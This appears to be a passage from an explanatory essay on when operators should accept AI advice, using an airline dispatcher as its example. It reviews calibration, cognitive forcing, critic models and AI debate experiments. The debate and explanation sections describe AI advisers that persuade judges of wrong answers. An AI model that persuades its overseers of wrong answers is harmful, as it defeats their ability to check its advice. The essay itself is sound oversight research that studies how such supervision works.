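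This arithmetic requires the stated probability to be calibrated, which means that about 80% of the recommendations marked "80%" are right. Testing calibration takes many cases. If 85 of 100 recommendations marked "85%" were right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 91%, a range that includes the threshold. Distinguishing 85% from 83% would take roughly 1,800 cases.

### When the record does not fit the case

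A planner can be well calibrated on average but badly wrong about one kind of flight. Suppose it was right in 874 of 950 past cases without snow and 26 of 50 in snow. Its overall record is 900 of 1,000, or 90%, which is above the threshold for the shortcut. But its record in snow is only 52%, and accepting its advice there at those stakes would lose almost 1.9 units on average. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail in snowy landscapes. Experienced photographers recognise such scenes and override it.

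The dispatcher can do the same only if she knows what conditions the planner's record covers. "Right in 26 of 50 past cases in snow" would help her more than "90% accurate". If the planner has no past cases in snow, the display should show that too, because its overall record is then weak evidence of how accurate it will be tonight.

Every flight differs from past ones in some way, so a dispatcher who overrides the planner at every difference will discard a lot of good advice. A difference matters if it could plausibly affect what the planner gets wrong. Snow could, because it changes how an aircraft brakes, but a new flight number would not.

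### Whether people use a confidence figure well

A perfectly consistent decision-maker would need only a calibrated probability and a threshold, but people in experiments are less consistent. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study in which participants answered difficult questions alone, then saw a system's answer, and then an explanation. The researchers told them that the system had historically been right about 76% of the time. Participants got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, which made them more confident but no more accurate. If the 76% held for these questions, they would have done far better by accepting every answer. However, the study's test statistics imply only about 27 participants.

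*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that a system's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, but explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The paper also cites medical research in which advice with confidence scores led to more accurate diagnoses than advice without them, so the scores can help in some settings.

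*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites earlier work in which displayed confidence helped people adjust their trust but was not enough to improve joint decisions. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, people misjudge the weight of probabilities and tend to give high ones too little. The researchers adjusted calibrated confidence figures to allow for this, and people's decisions improved. But the adjusted figures could mislead an operator who accepts advice only above a set confidence threshold. If her threshold were 83% and the display raised 80% to 88% to offset her expected caution, she would accept advice that she should decline.

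People's confidence in themselves can change too. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that it moved towards the confidence the system displayed. So when a dispatcher compares her confidence with the planner's to judge which of them is more likely to be right, the planner's figure may already have influenced hers. She could avoid this by writing down her own confidence before seeing the planner's.

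Software could also apply the threshold and send people only the doubtful cases. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers. A fact-checking system and human raters each judged whether the sentences were accurate. The researchers ran the system 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. This measure was fairly well calibrated.

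The system was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of the raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the system's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters' vote was right 71.3% of the time and the system 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts for those 280 and the system's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, better than either alone. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. The method also depends on people being more accurate than the system where its confidence is low. If dispatchers are less accurate than the planner on its low-confidence cases, sending them those cases will reduce overall accuracy.

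### Proven accuracy or reasons

A system's good record on similar cases may be reason enough to accept its advice without an explanation. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine, demonstrated accuracy should matter more than explanation. Doctors were justified in prescribing aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they had good evidence that it worked. Many plausible accounts of how a treatment works have turned out to be false. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues added in 2021 that current explanation methods can't establish whether a medical system's decision about an individual patient is sound, and recommended rigorous validation instead.

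The case for relying on measured error rates rather than explanations is strongest where operators can't judge the reasons given. Several experiments have found that an explanation can persuade a physician who can't evaluate it, which may weaken the protection that a measured error rate provides. Suppose one system is right 95% of the time without explanations and another is right 90% of the time with them. If a physician can't spot the second system's mistakes, her patients are better off with the first.

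In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine Herbert, a personnel manager whose company uses a system to rank job applicants. The system ranks April, a Black woman, last, perhaps because of her race and sex. If it rejects her automatically, and nobody could have foreseen the discrimination, there may be nobody to hold responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues argue that closing this gap often requires a person to make the final decision.

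But merely putting Herbert in charge doesn't close the gap. People are usually responsible only for what they were in a position to know. If Herbert follows the ranking without learning what produced it, he may be responsible for rejecting April's application but not for discriminating against her. To be responsible for the discrimination too, he needs to know the system's reasons, so that he can act on them or dispute them.

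Baum and colleagues also mention a case in which a system's recommendation is the best one given its information, and the operator knows something the system doesn't. Together, the two sets of facts would show that the recommendation is terrible, but she can't combine them because she doesn't know what the system relied on. It seems wrong to blame her for the result. The dispatcher who knows about Hanover's full parking stands could be in this position.

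The argument from accuracy shows that an operator can be justified in accepting advice without reasons if someone has tested the system on similar cases, but it doesn't help her decide whether a case is similar or what to do with a fact the system lacks. The argument from responsibility shows that an organisation shouldn't hold her answerable for a decision while withholding what she needs to make it, though this doesn't show that reasons will make her decisions more accurate. The reasons must also be faithful, because an after-the-fact justification about April's qualifications would leave Herbert as ignorant as before.

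An organisation could instead hold the people who approved the system responsible for its errors, and ask operators only to follow it within tested limits. Baum and colleagues object that nobody may have been able to foresee a particular fault, and that users who can't be blamed have little incentive to be careful. These are good reasons for caution, but they matter less where the system's errors are well measured and operators could add little by being careful. An airline that chooses this arrangement should say so openly, and not leave a dispatcher's name on decisions she had no real power to assess.

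### Evidence for and against each option

Tim Miller proposed in 2023 that a system should help people evaluate options without recommending one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes this among approaches that encourage users to consider the evidence for themselves. As Fok and Weld describe it, the system presents evidence for and against several decisions. For the Hamburg flight, with some invented details, the display might look like this.

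| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Hanover | Nearest open airport with a long enough runway; lands with 30 minutes of fuel | Braking report two hours old; parking not checked |
| Bremen | Dry runway; parking available | Night curfew; further away |
| Circle for 10 minutes | Hamburg may reopen | Leaves 20 minutes of fuel on landing at Hanover |

Withholding the recommendation is meant to keep the dispatcher from fixing on it and looking only for evidence that supports it. She also sees that parking is uncertain at one airport and settled at the other, which a paragraph in favour of Hanover might not mention. But she still depends on the planner to choose the options and the evidence.

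Jain and colleagues tested something close to this, though they didn't arrange the evidence by option. For the 280 sentences on which the system's verdict was uncertain, they showed separate groups of raters different parts of its output. Some saw only its search results and the quotations it had selected. Others also saw its reasoning, verdict or confidence.

Raters who saw only search results and quotations, without the system's verdict, were right 79.3% of the time when that verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the system's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the system was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Evidence alone was the only form of help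 that made raters more accurate when the system was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong.

Later, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Their unaided accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and seeing the full output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate than they were without help. Combining the system with evidence-assisted raters had given 91.3% overall, but combining it with practised, unaided raters gave 90.3%. Some of the earlier improvement over the original 89.3% may therefore have come from practice.

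Withholding the recommendation will also cause mistakes when the system weighs evidence much better than the operator does, because its recommendation is then the most useful thing it provides. Jain and colleagues' results come from sentences on which the raters did better than the system. Miller's proposal seems most promising for cases like these, where people judge better than the system, and for decisions that depend on values, such as how much delay to accept for a slightly safer landing.

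### Deciding before seeing the advice

Zana Buçinca and colleagues proposed another way to keep people thinking, called cognitive forcing. One version requires the operator to make her own decision before she sees the system's. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), their designs reduced over-reliance, but such benefits often come with lower usability and satisfaction. Fok and Weld add that cognitive forcing takes time and effort, and the burden on a dispatcher of working out every diversion herself could outweigh the benefit of preventing mistakes.

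Deciding first is the only way she can get an independent opinion to compare with the planner's. As with two independent planners, agreement makes the advice more likely to be right. If she is right 80% of the time and the planner 90% in choosing between two airports, and their errors are unrelated, the planner will be right 97% of the time when they agree and only 69% when they disagree. With the stakes of the storm shortcut, she would accept the advice if they agreed and look for more information if they disagreed. If she sees the planner's choice first, her agreement no longer provides this evidence, because the planner may have influenced her.

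However, deciding first doesn't guarantee that an operator will keep using her own knowledge. In Chen, Gao and Liang's hiring experiment, participants always decided first, but seeing the system's reasoning still reduced the benefit they got from knowing a fact the system lacked.

A lighter requirement may keep much of the benefit. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared ways of making people think about a writing assistant's proposed plan. Focusing on the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Users thought what-if questions were more helpful, which is another case of people preferring a design that helps them less. An airline could ask its dispatcher to confirm two or three assumptions, such as available parking, before the planner's advice takes effect. It should probably reserve full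 independent decisions for rare, expensive choices.

### A second system as critic

A critic is a system that looks for faults in another system's output. When advice is too complicated to check as a whole, a critic can help by pointing to a part the operator can check. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find errors in computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written code and described each one. They then rated critiques of the code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would score well.

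CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about fifty minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

CriticGPT also invented bugs. Its longer critiques covered more real problems but contained more false ones. Reviewers who edited a critique by CriticGPT often deleted comments but seldom added any. The edited critiques were more thorough than those people wrote alone, and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own. However, Jain and colleagues point out that the teams of reviewers and CriticGPT did not outperform CriticGPT overall.

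Reviewers could run the code to see whether a reported bug was real. A dispatcher could likewise check the objection "the braking report predates the rain", but not "the storm may drift further south than forecast". A critic can always find an objection like the second. Unless the dispatcher knows how often the critic's objections prove correct, and how often it objects to good advice, she can't tell how much an objection should lower her confidence.

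### Debates with human judges

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They hoped lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that a judge who couldn't solve the problem could still identify the better case. Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations resemble a single round of such a debate, except that one model wrote both sides. In a full debate, each side can answer the other.

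The first experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people one written argument for each of two answers to a question about a long passage, but the arguments did not make them more accurate. The team then added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), which made no significant difference either. People wrote the arguments in both experiments, and judges in the second could look at the passage for a limited time.

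Debate did better when judges couldn't see the text. In Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, members of a university debating team and the researchers argued about science-fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. They could show the judge short, verified quotations. The researchers compared debate with a single adviser, whom they assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were more accurate with debates, which were also about a third shorter. But when GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate was no better than a single adviser.

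Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find a benefit with AI debaters, again with hidden stories and verified quotations. When the judges were language models, more persuasive debaters made verdicts more accurate, but a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate. The single-adviser result is relevant to designers who plan to make one system's advice more convincing.

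Some of this success may come from showing the judge more of the relevant text, since each debater has a reason to quote the passages that help its side. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that the quotes were part of what helped. Debate would still help a dispatcher who has no time to search a planner's data, but it is less likely to help her judge a forecast whose evidence she can already see.

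Recent experiments have moved from stories to factual claims. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, with AI debaters who could cite scientific sources. Half the judges held mainstream views and half were sceptics. Among mainstream judges, debate had a clear advantage over a single adviser, but the difference among sceptics could have been due to chance. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used obscure scientific and technological subjects and gave the debaters no special documents.

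| | What the judge lacked | Without or before help | After a single adviser | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Time to read the whole text | 75% | Not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | The scientific sources | 63% | 60% | 70% |
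| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the subject | 41% | 49% | 58% |

In the last row, the debate group's rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the percentages imply only 92 judges, who could have scored 50% by guessing between the two answers. Judges with a single adviser began at 51.3%, so the debate group had more room to improve. In a rough comparison, the difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be chance. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts in which judges were most confident, accuracy across their debate and group-discussion experiments rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but this covered only 27.6% of the verdicts. Even 75.0% would fall short of the 83% that the storm shortcut requires.

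Jain and colleagues included a brief debate among their forms of help, in which two full outputs argued for opposite verdicts. The debate made no detectable difference, whether the system was right or wrong, and raters did significantly better with the evidence alone. The two arguments may have cancelled out, or raters may have ignored both.

Debate also takes time. Rahman and colleagues' tasks lasted about eleven minutes each, which is too long for most diversions but might suit an auditor or a panel of doctors.

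These experiments also start from even odds, since one of the two answers is right and the judge has no record to go by. An operator with a good planner starts with much better odds. If the planner is right 90% of the time, a judge who is right 84% of the time after a debate would reduce accuracy by following every verdict. She should instead combine the verdict with the planner's record. If the debate's accuracy doesn't depend on whether the planner was right, a verdict in the planner's favour raises the chance that its advice is right to about 98%, and a verdict against it lowers the chance to 63%, which is still better than even but too low for the shortcut.

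Parrish and colleagues' second experiment suggests that letting people decline to answer may be just as useful. The researchers changed the payments so that judges did better to abstain when they were less than 75% sure. Among judges who had read arguments and rebuttals, wrong answers fell from 20.7% to 13.3%, and right answers fell from 72.2% to 64.7%. If a right answer earns one unit and a wrong one loses three, as a 75% threshold implies, their average result per 100 questions rose from about 10 to 25 units. Reading the arguments had not produced a similar gain.

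### Accepting, deferring, seeking information or refusing

An operator can apply the same rule whichever kind of support she has:

1. Work out what happens if she doesn't follow the advice, and use that and the stakes to set the threshold.
2. Estimate the chance that the advice is right from the system's record on similar cases, then adjust it for anything she knows that the system doesn't.
3. Seek more information if it could change her decision, would arrive in time and would cost less than it is worth.
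4. If someone better placed to judge this kind of case is available, defer to that person.
5. Otherwise, accept the advice if its chance of being right is above the threshold, and refuse it if not.

The value of information depends on how close the decision is. Suppose a pilot flying just ahead could tell the dispatcher for certain whether the gap in the storms will stay open. If the planner's advice has an 80% chance of being right, she would otherwise decline the shortcut and gain nothing. With the pilot's report, she would take it in the 80% of cases where the gap stays open, so the report is worth up to 0.8 units. At 95%, she would take the shortcut anyway for an average gain of 0.7, and the report would raise this to 0.95, so it would add only 0.25. At 50%, the report would be worth 0.5. It is most valuable when the chance is near the threshold for taking the shortcut. For chance events,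 there may be nobody to ask, and the only way to learn more is to wait. Circling for ten minutes gives the crew more information about the weather but uses fuel.

Deferring means handing the decision to someone else, such as the captain or a senior dispatcher, who needs the same facts and enough time to use them. Passing a case to a colleague who knows no more about it only shifts the responsibility.

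Refusing advice also requires an alternative. The aircraft taking the shortcut can stay on its original route, but the Hamburg flight has to land somewhere. If Hanover has a 70% chance of being the right choice and every other option is worse, the dispatcher should accept Hanover and, because 70% is low, prepare for trouble.

Sometimes nobody can give a credible probability that the advice is right, because the system is new or the case is unlike any before it. The dispatcher can still use the threshold. If wrong advice would lose 5 and right advice would gain 1, she needs good grounds for thinking the advice is at least 83% likely to be right, and without a record she probably has none. If wrong advice would lose 1 and right advice would gain 5, the threshold is only 17%, and she can reasonably try the advice and see what happens.

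The dispatcher should record the probability that the advice is right, the alternative, and the reason for her choice when she makes it. A reviewer can then judge the decision by what she knew at the time, and the airline can pool the entries to find out whether advice that dispatchers accepted at a probability of 90% was right nine times in ten.
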